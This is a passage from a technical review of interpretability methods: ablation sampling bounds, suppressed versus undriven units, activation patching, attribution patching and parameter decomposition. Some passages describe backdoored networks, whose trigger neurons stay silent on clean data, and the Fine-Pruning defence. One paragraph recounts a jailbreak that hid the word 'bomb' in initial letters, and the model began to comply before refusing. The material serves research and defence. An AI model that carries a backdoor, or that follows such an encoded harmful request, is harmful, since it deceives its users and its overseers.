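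Part of this instability comes from the selection step. A connection can move from just above the cut-off to just below it between samples, even if its score hardly changes. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, so it could be low because the less important connections vary, even if the important ones are stable. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

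Rewording the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799, but another study found that rewording can matter far more. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The sentences followed several templates, or fixed patterns with slots for different words. The templates split into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template in a second small model, Pythia-160M, and on two other tasks.

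These results are compatible. Méloux and colleagues did not reword the verb task, and they compared circuits built from whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences. Averaging over both groups of templates could hide that the model uses two mechanisms.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. That is a strong conclusion to draw from small models and artificial sentences, but their result does show that a large sample can be narrow. A thousand sentences from one template give a precise estimate for that template, but the estimate may not hold for the task as a whole. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to keep circuits from changing with the dataset by guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the data, though the guarantee would not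 cover larger changes.

### What a null result can establish

Suppose a researcher draws n independent inputs from D and the unit is inactive on all of them. If the unit's true firing rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the firing rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. With 1,000 inputs, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the unit fires on no more than about 0.3% of inputs in D. With 100,000, the bound falls to 0.003%.

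The inputs have to be independent, but tokens from the same document are not. If the unit never fires in 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the researcher has a million tokens but only 1,000 independent documents. The result supports the claim that the unit fires in at most 0.3% of documents, but not the claim that it fires on at most 3 tokens per million.

The 95% also applies to each unit separately. If 10,000 units each fire on exactly 0.3% of inputs, about 500 of them will be silent throughout a typical sample of 1,000 inputs. A researcher who screens a whole network this way should expect to miss some units that fire more often than the bound.

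A bound on how often a unit fires doesn't limit how large its effect is when it fires. It can limit the average effect if the output measure has a fixed range. For example, accuracy on a single question can change by at most 1, so zero-ablating a ReLU neuron that fires on at most 0.3% of questions can change average accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Loss has no upper limit, so a unit that fires on very few inputs could still have a large effect on average loss. Rare inputs can also be numerous, since 0.3% of 10 million queries is 30,000.

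The same calculation works for a unit that does fire. If ablating the unit changes the model's answer on none of 1,000 independent inputs, the 95% upper bound on the share of answers that ablation would change is again about 0.3%. This bound is often more useful because it applies directly to the effect of ablation.

None of this applies to inputs outside D. If a researcher tests the toy network on 1,000 questions about known names, the decline unit is inactive on all of them. The bound is correct for those questions, but the unit fires on every question about an unknown name.

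### Units that are silent on ordinary data

Backdoored networks are the clearest example of the limits of testing only on ordinary inputs. An attacker trains such a network to behave normally on ordinary inputs but misbehave on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a small mark added to a photograph. The units that respond to the trigger can stay inactive throughout a test on ordinary photographs, however many are used, because none of the photographs contains the trigger.

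*Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a defence against backdoor attacks that relies on some neurons responding to the attacker's trigger but staying inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs the network on clean inputs, ranks the neurons by average activation, and removes them starting with the least active. The first neurons removed are inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next group responds only to the trigger, so removing it makes the attack less successful while accuracy on clean inputs stays about the same. After that, the defender removes neurons that are active on clean inputs, and accuracy falls.

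In the networks tested, the attack's success rate dropped only after the defender had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons. When the defender stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by more than 4%, the resulting networks were immune to the attacks. An ablation test on clean inputs would have given the useless neurons and the backdoor neurons about the same score, close to zero, so distinguishing them would have required triggered inputs.

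Supporters of whole-range testing can reply that the test on clean inputs correctly showed that the backdoor neurons don't matter for ordinary photographs. A claim about security concerns a different population, which includes any input an attacker might choose. This reply is correct, but it doesn't help a defender sample from that population without knowing the trigger.

### Reporting more than the mean

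An obvious objection to whole-range testing is that an average dilutes rare effects. These two units, each tested on 10,000 inputs, have the same mean effect:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on each input | 0.005 on all 10,000 | 5 on 10 inputs, 0 on the other 9,990 |
| Mean effect | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.16 |
| Largest effect | 0.005 | 5 |

The objection applies to reporting only the mean. A random sample also provides the standard deviation and the largest effect, which distinguish these two units. A researcher can report the mean for each domain as well, which in the Llama 2 example would show that head 25 matters for code but not for prose.

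Domains that are rare in D may need extra inputs. If code makes up 8% of D, a random sample of 1,000 texts contains only about 80 code samples. The researcher can instead draw 500 code samples and 500 prose samples, report both means, and weight them by 0.08 and 0.92 to get the overall average. This avoids the selection bias of active-only testing because the researcher chooses inputs by source, not by the unit's activation.

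The largest effect of ablating a unit tends to grow with the number of inputs tested, so researchers should compare units on samples of the same size. They should also measure a large effect again on new inputs of the same kind, since an extreme result can come from something peculiar to one prompt.

Dividing by a small number can also create extreme scores. Wu and colleagues studied a common measure of a circuit's error, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and takes the distance of that ratio from 1. The error reached about 80 on one sentence, while most sentences from the same template had low errors. Extreme scores usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. For example, if the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the error is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Reporting effects in their original units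 as well keeps readers from mistaking such a case for a serious failure.

If an effect never occurs in the sample, better reporting can't reveal it. Sampling by domain helps only if the researcher can name the domain in advance, which is easy for computer code but not for an attacker's secret trigger.

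## The case for paired inputs that change the unit's state

Zero ablation cannot show that a network gave an answer partly because a unit stayed off, whether the test uses only inputs on which the unit is active or the whole range of inputs. To test for this, some researchers pair an input on which the unit is inactive with a similar one on which it is active.

In the toy network from the first section, the decline unit, D, shows its effect on a known name only when the researcher sets it to 1. A question that differs only in the name supplies that value.

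### Undriven and suppressed units

A unit can be inactive because nothing drives it, or because something drives it while other units hold it down. The original toy network can't show the difference, because D always receives a drive of 1. Let q = 1 when the user asks a question about a person and q = 0 otherwise, and let

D = ReLU(q − 2k)

with k = 1 for a known name and y = 1 − 3D, as before.

| Input | q | k | Pre-activation of D | D | D if k is set to 0 |
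|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about an unknown name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question about a known name | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Request for a poem about the sea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Request for a poem about a known person | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

On the question about a known name, k suppresses D, and setting k to 0 turns D on. On the poem about the sea, nothing drives D, so removing suppression would not turn it on. The poem about a known person gives D its lowest pre-activation, but D stays off even when k is set to 0. When the drive varies between inputs, a very negative pre-activation is therefore a poor guide to whether suppression is what keeps a unit off.

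Forcing D on doesn't separate these cases either. It lowers y by 3 in all three rows where D is off, so the network would also decline to write the poems. This result explains little about why the network writes poems, because nothing in those requests tended to activate D.

The researcher therefore needs two measurements. Patching D and measuring y shows whether D's state matters for the output. Changing the suspected suppressor and measuring D shows whether that suppressor keeps D off. Heimersheim and Nanda include the activation of a key neuron or sparse feature among the measures a patching experiment can use, so the second measurement is an ordinary patching experiment that measures D instead of y.

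*DifFRACT* (2026) draws the same distinction in an image-generating diffusion model. Some of the model's features suppress a competing concept through negative connections. Switching the image from one concept to the other required intervening on both the features that were present and those that suppressed the alternative.

### The known-name circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku as an example of features whose inactivity may be key to a model's response. On the question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, sports features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. Part of the activation of the "can't answer" features came from features that are active on user-assistant exchanges in general. The rest came from "unfamiliar name" features,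 which were activated by the name itself and by a general feature for first names.

When the question was about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features were inactive or weaker. Features specific to Jordan turned on "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features still received general input from the user's question, so they were being suppressed. As the first section described, strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model name a sport. The reverse experiment, inhibiting those features on the Jordan question, worked less reliably and sometimes made the model reply with a word such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

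The same circuit helps explain a false answer. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. An explanation that listed only the features promoting the false title would leave out the partly suppressed "can't answer" features, which usually keep the model from guessing.

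Another case from the same research looks more like an undriven unit. A user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words, then asked the model to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model began to comply before refusing. At the decoded word, the features for harmful requests were weak or inactive. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the word with the request for instructions. They turned on a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the activation it had later in the reply. The features for harmful requests came on, and the model could refuse immediately. This suggests that these features had lacked a drive, although such a strong intervention might also have overcome a suppressor.

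### Why attribution graphs leave out inactive features

The researchers traced these circuits with attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt led to one output token. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors left by the features' imperfect reconstruction, and the possible output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

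A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its pre-activation.

An inactive feature has a(s) = 0, so every edge out of it is zero. In the toy network, on a question about a known name, the edge from D to y is 0 × (−3) = 0. A graph for y would therefore show only the constant 1 and omit the known-name signal, which reaches y only through D. The graph would account for y's full value but would not explain why the network answered instead of declining.

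Leaving out inactive features also keeps the graphs manageable. The network that stands in for the model has tens of millions of features, with around a hundred active at each token. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph as a target, because the edges leading into it don't depend on its own activation. For D, those edges would be +1 from the question and −2 from the known name, which would reveal the suppression. But researchers first have to know which feature to add, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method less useful for exploring without a hypothesis.

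Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts solved this problem. The researchers kept any feature that was active on at least one prompt in a pair. If each prompt has 20 tokens and each token has 100 active features, two prompts give at most 4,000 features to examine.

Studying the connections between features across all prompts can still miss a suppressor's effect on its target. Many of those connections are interference with no real function, and a natural way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are often active together. But a suppressor and its target are rarely active together, because the suppressor turns the target off. In the toy network, k and D are never both on, so this filter would discard the most important connection.

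### Features that are one ablation away

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest finding suppressed features by ablating active features and collecting the inactive ones that are only "one ablation away" from being active. They do not report results for this method.

The graph's notation shows how the search could work. Let h(t) be the pre-activation of an inactive feature t, and θ(t) the threshold above which it comes on. Ablating feature s removes its edge, so, counting only direct connections, t comes on if

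h(t) − A(s→t) > θ(t)

For D on a known name, this is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is above D's threshold of 0, so the search identifies D as suppressed. On the poem about the sea, D is undriven and has no incoming negative edge to remove, so the search correctly skips it.

A search that ablates one feature at a time can miss a feature with two suppressors. Suppose a "known answer" signal, m, also inhibits D, so that D = ReLU(1 − 2k − 2m) on questions about people. When both signals are on, the pre-activation is −3, and removing either one raises it only to −1, so D stays inactive. Claude's "can't answer" features receive inhibition from both "known entity" and "known answer" features, so the search might miss the features that motivated it. Ablating two at a time would help, but 2,000 active features form about 2 million pairs.

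A similar experiment gives some idea of how common such release may be. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) describes ablating features in models of single-cell biology and recording the changes in later features. In one run, ablating 120 features had 52,116 consistent effects on later features, about 20% of which were increases. The paper attributes these increases to release from suppression. In the other three runs, the share ranged from 11% to 35%. These figures may overstate how often an ablation turns on an inactive feature, because a feature that increased could already have been active.

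### Neurons that encode an absence

Hesse and colleagues define encoded absences, which the first section introduced, through a paired comparison. In the context of input x, a neuron encodes the absence of concept c if

activation(x with c) < activation(x without c)

The context matters because the neuron must have a positive drive for the concept to counteract. Adding a known name to a question about a person lowers D from 1 to 0, but adding one to a request for a poem leaves D at 0.

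Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative connection from one that responded to green. Training had produced the same combination of drive and negative weight that they had built by hand.

Attribution methods handle neurons like this poorly because they mark the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. A photograph of an Irish setter contains no other breed's snout to mark, even if the classifier relies on that absence. Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate the attribution for "Irish setter" on images of other classes. Regions that count against "Irish setter" in those images may show concepts whose absence the classifier uses. The researcher doesn't have to name the concept beforehand, but attribution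 maps are noisy, so such a region doesn't prove that the classifier uses the concept's absence.

To test for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found the image patches that lowered each unit's activation most. They then took the 100 images that most activated the unit and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation in three networks.

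| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least activating patches lowered the units' average activation by 68%, compared with 10% for random patches. In ResNet-50, the reductions were 83% and 11%. The images already activated the units strongly, so this is good evidence of suppression. It doesn't show that lowering their activation changed the classifier's answer.

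In a second experiment, which measured the networks' answers, Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions on a dataset where a colourful patch appeared in every benign image and no malignant one. One network had no correction for this bias. A second had a standard correction, which discourages the network from using the patch as evidence for the correct class. A third had a correction that also discourages it from using the patch as evidence against the other class.

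| Correction | Accuracy on malignant images without a patch | Accuracy on malignant images with a patch | Average accuracy when no image has a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0% | 51% |
| Presence only | 88% | 17% | 77% |
| Presence and absence | 88% | 43% | 81% |

With the standard correction, adding a patch to malignant images still cut accuracy from 88% to 17%, because the network had learned to treat the absence of a patch as a sign of malignancy. The fuller correction raised average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, matching a network trained without the bias. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this correction removes the bias, which seems too strong because adding a patch still cut accuracy on malignant images from 88% to 43%.

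### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Searching for the inputs that lower a unit most can select inputs on which the unit would be inactive anyway. In the toy network, the lowest pre-activation came from a poem about a known person, where D had no drive and suppression made no difference. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) make this point about image classifiers in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*. A ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so pushing an inactive unit further down doesn't change its output.

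They also found that the images that most inhibited a feature were hard to interpret in the later layers of the classifier InceptionV1. In the first layer, people who had seen the images that most excited a feature could learn to predict which images would most inhibit it, but they could not do this in later layers.

Hamblin and colleagues study "maximally tense" images instead, which excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. They multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to it, then add up the positive and negative contributions separately. Call the sizes of these sums E⁺ and E⁻. The feature's pre-activation is approximately

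E⁺ − E⁻

and a tense image has large values of both. In the toy network, a question about a known name has E⁺ = 1 and E⁻ = 2. The poem about the sea has 0 and 0, and the poem about a known person has 0 and 2. Only the question is tense.

The same split separated the images that left a curve-responsive unit inactive. Images with both sums near zero showed plain areas of colour, which left the unit undriven. Some tense images contained one curve that excited the unit and another, elsewhere in the image, that inhibited it. In other tense images, excitation and inhibition came from the same place, which made those images harder to interpret.

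Large opposing sums can also arise without any meaningful suppression. Networks often represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. Unrelated features then interfere with one another, and negative weights cancel the interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. In networks with fewer neurons, a number could make large positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, many features were also tense on the same images, as expected if they interfere with one another. Tense images can therefore help a researcher find a possible suppressor, but the researcher still has to remove it and check that the unit becomes active.

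### Building a pair

A good pair changes the unit's state and as little else as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the choice matters with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Different changes to the names let patching trace different properties:

| Second prompt | What patching can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John gave | Which names appear |
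| John and Mary … Mary gave | The recipient's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | The recipient's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | Whether a name is repeated |

Replacing Michael Jordan with Michael Batkin removes a known name that suppresses Claude's "can't answer" features and adds an unfamiliar name that activates them. Both changes raise the features' activation, so the pair can't show how much each contributes. Hesse and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that explain a classifier by swapping parts of images. A third prompt could help, such as one that asks what sport someone plays without naming the person. If the "can't answer" features are active there too, they don't need an unfamiliar name to activate them.

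Two names also differ in ways unrelated to fame, such as spelling, so the researcher should repeat the test with many pairs. As in tests on active inputs, matched control units help, but here they should also change from inactive to active between the two prompts.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that patching can use matching positions. Invented names can make this difficult because they may split into more tokens than famous ones.

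### Which way to patch

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies an activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

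In the toy network, if the behaviour is answering and the clean prompt is a question about a known name, noising sets D to 1 on that prompt and makes the network decline, so D had to be off for the network to answer. Denoising sets D to 0 on the question about the unknown name and makes the network answer, so turning D off is sufficient.

In this example, denoising is the same as zero ablation on an active input. For ReLU neurons and sparse features, the inactive state is always zero, so copying it in repeats the active-only test. The other half of the paired test is new because it turns on an inactive unit at a strength that a closely related input produced, although the resulting combination of activations may still be off-distribution.

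The two directions can give different answers. Suppose the toy network has two decline units, both active on unknown names and inactive on known ones, and its output is

y = 1 − 3D₁ − 3D₂

On an unknown name, y = −5. Turning off either D₁ or D₂ alone raises y only to −2, so the network still declines. On a known name, y = 1, and turning on either unit lowers y to −2, which makes the network decline. A researcher who counts changed decisions would miss both units by turning them off one at a time on inputs where they are active, but would find them by turning each one on where it is inactive.

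Heimersheim and Nanda explain that if a behaviour needs two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one does not restore it. If either component is enough, they say, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it. In the example, answering needs both D₁ and D₂ to be off, so noising is the better test.

Denoising can also hide the units that control the one being patched. When a researcher copies D = 0 into a run on an unknown name, the network answers even though the known-name signal is still absent. This shows that D's inactivity is enough to produce an answer, but not what normally makes D inactive. Finding the cause takes a separate test in which the researcher changes the earlier units and measures D.

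### Replacing words or adding noise

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its key words, so they don't have to find suitable replacements. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods by copying activations from clean prompts into corrupted ones.

One test used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", with the language model GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring layers around the middle of the network peaked clearly near layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than with replaced words, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacing words gave the more concentrated result, so noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak.

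Zhang and Nanda looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences like the one about John and Mary. When they measured the probability of the correct name, they found three of the four heads in one known group by replacing a word, and two by using noise. In another group of two heads, they found one by using noise and none by replacing a word.

They think noise may disrupt the model's normal workings as well as remove information. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name. Replacing a name preserved this pattern with the roles of the names exchanged. After noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads fully recovered the model's preference for the correct name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

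Noise is therefore a risky way to create the second input in a pair for an inactive unit. If the unit activates, the cause may be a change in meaning or a disruption that no ordinary text would produce. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words whenever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists.

Even with replacement, the result can depend on which word is changed. Changing only the second mention of the repeated name led most methods to miss most of the three heads that copy the answer, while changing the first mention and the recipient's name let almost every method find all three.

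### Narrow contrasts and prior hypotheses

Critics of paired tests can object that a pair tests only the difference between its two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that distinguish the two people, but not components that respond to political leaders in general, because those have the same state on both prompts. It also doesn't test units that are inactive on both prompts.

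This narrowness is useful when the claim is narrow. If the claim is that Claude answers a question about Michael Jordan because certain features are off, a prompt about an unfamiliar person is the right comparison. To test a general claim about known names, the researcher needs a random sample of them, each paired with an unfamiliar name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using narrow contrasts to explore what a component does, then using a wide set of prompts that varies everything in the proposed explanation. Even a wide set of pairs doesn't show how often each kind of input occurs naturally, so the researcher also needs those frequencies to estimate an average effect.

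A more serious limit is that researchers need a hypothesis first. Someone had to suspect that familiarity with a name mattered before comparing Jordan with Batkin. But that hypothesis was about the prompts, which people can read. The researchers didn't have to guess that "can't answer" features existed, because the comparison identified the relevant features among tens of millions. Using images from other classes requires even less of a hypothesis, because the researcher only has to supply a varied set of images.

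Sometimes no one knows which inputs to contrast, as when a defender has never seen a backdoor's trigger. Searching for features that a single ablation activates would help only if other units were suppressing the backdoor neurons, not if the neurons were inactive because the trigger was missing.

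## The case for letting causal effect choose the inputs

A paired test requires researchers to guess which contrast between inputs matters. They can avoid the guess by estimating a unit's causal effect across a large set of unselected inputs, then studying the inputs where the estimate is largest.

They argue that an ablation test is meant to find a unit's effect on the output, and that activation is only a proxy for this. A unit can be strongly active on an input while later layers cancel its contribution or don't use it. It can also be inactive on an input where activating it would change the answer, like the decline unit, D, in the toy network. On this view, a unit is "in use" on an input only if changing it there changes the output.

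### Estimating effects from gradients

Measuring every effect directly takes a separate run of the model for each unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation at once. For an input x and a second input x′:

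estimated effect = (a(x′) − a(x)) × gradient at a(x)

The researcher

1. runs the model on x and on x′, saving every activation;
2. runs a backward pass on x to get the gradient at every unit;
3. multiplies each unit's gradient by its change in activation;
4. patches the cases with the largest estimates, to measure their true effects.

On a question about a known name, the toy network has D = 0 and y = 1 − 3D, so the gradient of y with respect to D is −3. On an unknown name, D is 1, so the estimate is (1 − 0) × (−3) = −3. This exactly equals the effect of patching D because y is linear in D.

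The method fails one step earlier in the network. The pre-activation of D is −1 on the known name, where the ReLU is flat, so a small change in the pre-activation does not affect y and the gradient is 0. The method also misses the known-name signal, k, because of the same inactive ReLU.

| Patched on a known name | Change | Gradient | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 to 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
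| Pre-activation of D | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| k | 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Kramár and colleagues measure neurons after the activation function for this reason. This fixes the estimate for D, but the estimate for k, the unit that suppresses D, is still zero. Swapping the two prompts helps. On the unknown name, D's ReLU is active and the gradient at k is 6, so the estimated effect of setting k to 1 is +6. The true effect is +3, because D cannot fall below zero. The estimate is twice the true effect, but it still leads the researcher to k, which an estimate of zero would not do.

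Kramár and colleagues used these estimates to rank units on given prompts, but a researcher can also use them to rank inputs for a given unit. When they tested the estimates on a pair of unrelated passages, the estimates were only somewhat less effective than on carefully matched prompts. This is only one pair, but it suggests that a researcher can pair texts at random and use the estimates to find the interesting ones.

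Random pairing is wasteful for rare units, because a unit active on 1 input in 10,000 changes state in only about 1 random pair in 5,000. The researcher can instead choose a typical active value v and compute (v − a(x)) × gradient on every input, which takes one forward and one backward pass per input.

### How AtP* recovers missed effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why the gradient misses large effects, and they call their corrected method AtP*.

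The more important one for attention heads is the flat region that hid k in the toy network. A head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token is in such a region. Suppose the weight is 99.9% and a patch lowers that token's score by 10. The weight falls to about 4%. But the gradient at the starting point is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, and multiplying it by 10 gives an estimated fall of about one percentage point.

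AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly after each patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for every head takes less compute than two extra runs. In the toy network, the equivalent would be to recompute the ReLU after patching k, which gives D = 1. Multiplying by the gradient at D, which is −3, then gives the correct answer.

The other reason is that a unit's effects can cancel, because it can push the output one way directly and the other way through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. An estimate of −0.99 for the indirect effect is off by only 10%, but it makes the estimated total 0.01, ten times too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The worst misses that this corrected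 included two neurons whose direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. A third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues counted how many runs each method needed to find the units with the largest true effects in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The plain gradient estimate beat every alternative, including patching random groups of units, but AtP* found important units that the plain estimate had missed. They recommend leaving out the layer-by-layer step when averaging over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair.

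AtP* will still miss some units. To estimate how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the low-ranked units and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among them. The bound assumes that the effects of units patched together roughly add up. They tested how well AtP* ranks units but not how accurately it estimates the size of their effects, so researchers should use the estimates to decide which units to patch, then report the effects they measure by patching.

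### A faster estimate with the same blind spot

Arora and colleagues use RelP, a newer gradient method that another group developed at the same time. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input, then takes the gradient of this simplified model. They compared it with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. On the verb-agreement task with Llama 3.1 8B, RelP did better in almost all settings and needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to account for the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

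RelP may still miss units that act through a closed gate. It treats the SiLU, z × σ(z), as z times a constant, the value of σ(z) on the current input. At z = −10 that constant is about 0.000045. If a patch raises z to +10, the SiLU's output rises by about 10, but RelP estimates a rise of 0.0009.

Integrated gradients can handle this case. In the toy network, as the pre-activation goes from −1 to 1, the gradient is 0 over half the path and −3 over the other half. The average is −1.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of −3. RelP's better scores on verb agreement are good evidence that it finds the neurons that drive that behaviour, but a search for suppressors may need integrated gradients, which is slower.

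### Training a network to predict what can go

A gradient estimates the effect of a removal without carrying it out. In parameter decomposition, researchers split a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts and train a second network to predict which parts can be removed on each input. They test these predictions during training by removing those parts.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

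W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Subcomponent c reads how far the incoming activations point along v_c and writes the result along u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

For each subcomponent and input, a learned causal importance function outputs a number g between 0 and 1. During training, the subcomponent is multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

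where r is a random number between 0 and 1. With g = 1 the subcomponent always stays whole. With g = 0 the mask can take any value, including 0, and with g = 0.95 the subcomponent can lose up to 5% of its strength. The masked model has to give the same output as the original for every combination of masks. A penalty on g pushes the importance of every subcomponent towards zero, since otherwise the function could satisfy the requirement by setting g to 1 everywhere.

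### Why removing everything at once is too easy a test

An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to pick the most important components on each input and ran the model with all the others removed. Researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input needs, and gradients are often poor estimates of importance. Complete removal is also a weak test in itself, as the toy network shows.

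Treat the −2 that connects k to D and the −3 that connects D to y as separate parts. These are the results on a known name:

| The −2 from k to D | The −3 from D to y | D | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0 | 1 |
| Kept | Removed | 0 | 1 |
| Removed | Kept | 1 | −2 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 | 1 |

Removing both parts leaves y at 1, so a test that removes every part judged unimportant could discard both. The remaining explanation would leave out the name, as an attribution graph does. Removing only the −2 reveals the mistake, because D becomes active and the network declines.

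On this input, a test of every combination would give the −3 an importance of 0 and the −2 0.5, since D stays off as long as at least half of the −2 remains. Ablating weights can therefore reveal suppression even on an input where D is inactive, so ablating D has no effect.

A decomposition that merely memorises would also score well under complete removal. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical decomposition with a separate component for each training example. Each component gives the right output on its own example and is marked as unimportant on all others. With the unimportant components removed, the decomposition would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but explain nothing. Random masks rule it out because they leave many of the unimportant components partly switched on, which spoils the output.

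Testing combinations also lets researchers merge explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on x₁ and another set for the output on x₂, a model with both sets should still give the right output on both inputs.

### From random masks to an adversary

Random masks test combinations only on average. Suppose the output breaks only when 20 particular subcomponents are all missing. If each is kept or removed with equal probability, a random mask removes all 20 about once in a million draws. When Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy models to language models, they found that training on random masks alone gave flawed decompositions.

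Their 2026 method, VPD, adds an adversary that uses gradient ascent to search for the masks that damage the output most. The adversary can weaken a subcomponent only as far as its predicted importance, g, allows, so it cannot weaken a subcomponent with g = 1. The table compares VPD's training losses with those of the 2025 method, SPD.

| What the loss penalises | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents | Yes | Yes |
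| Change in output under random masks | Yes, in all layers and in one layer at a time | Yes, in random subsets of the weight matrices |
| Change in output under adversarial masks | No | Yes |
| High causal importance | Yes | Yes |
| Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | No | Yes |

The last loss discourages one subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.

VPD also gives the importance function more information. In SPD, a tiny network for each subcomponent received only that subcomponent's activation. Two inputs with the same activation always got the same importance, even if removing the subcomponent mattered on only one of them, so SPD was in effect still choosing inputs by activation. VPD uses a single transformer that takes activations from every layer and every position in the text as input. It can learn, for example, that a strongly active subcomponent doesn't matter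 because a later computation suppresses its effect.

### Results on toy models and a small language model

SPD did well on toy models whose correct decompositions were known. One type of model stored 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10, and its correct decomposition had one subcomponent per feature. SPD recovered the subcomponents' directions almost exactly and their lengths to within about 1%. The earlier gradient-based method had made them about 10% too short.

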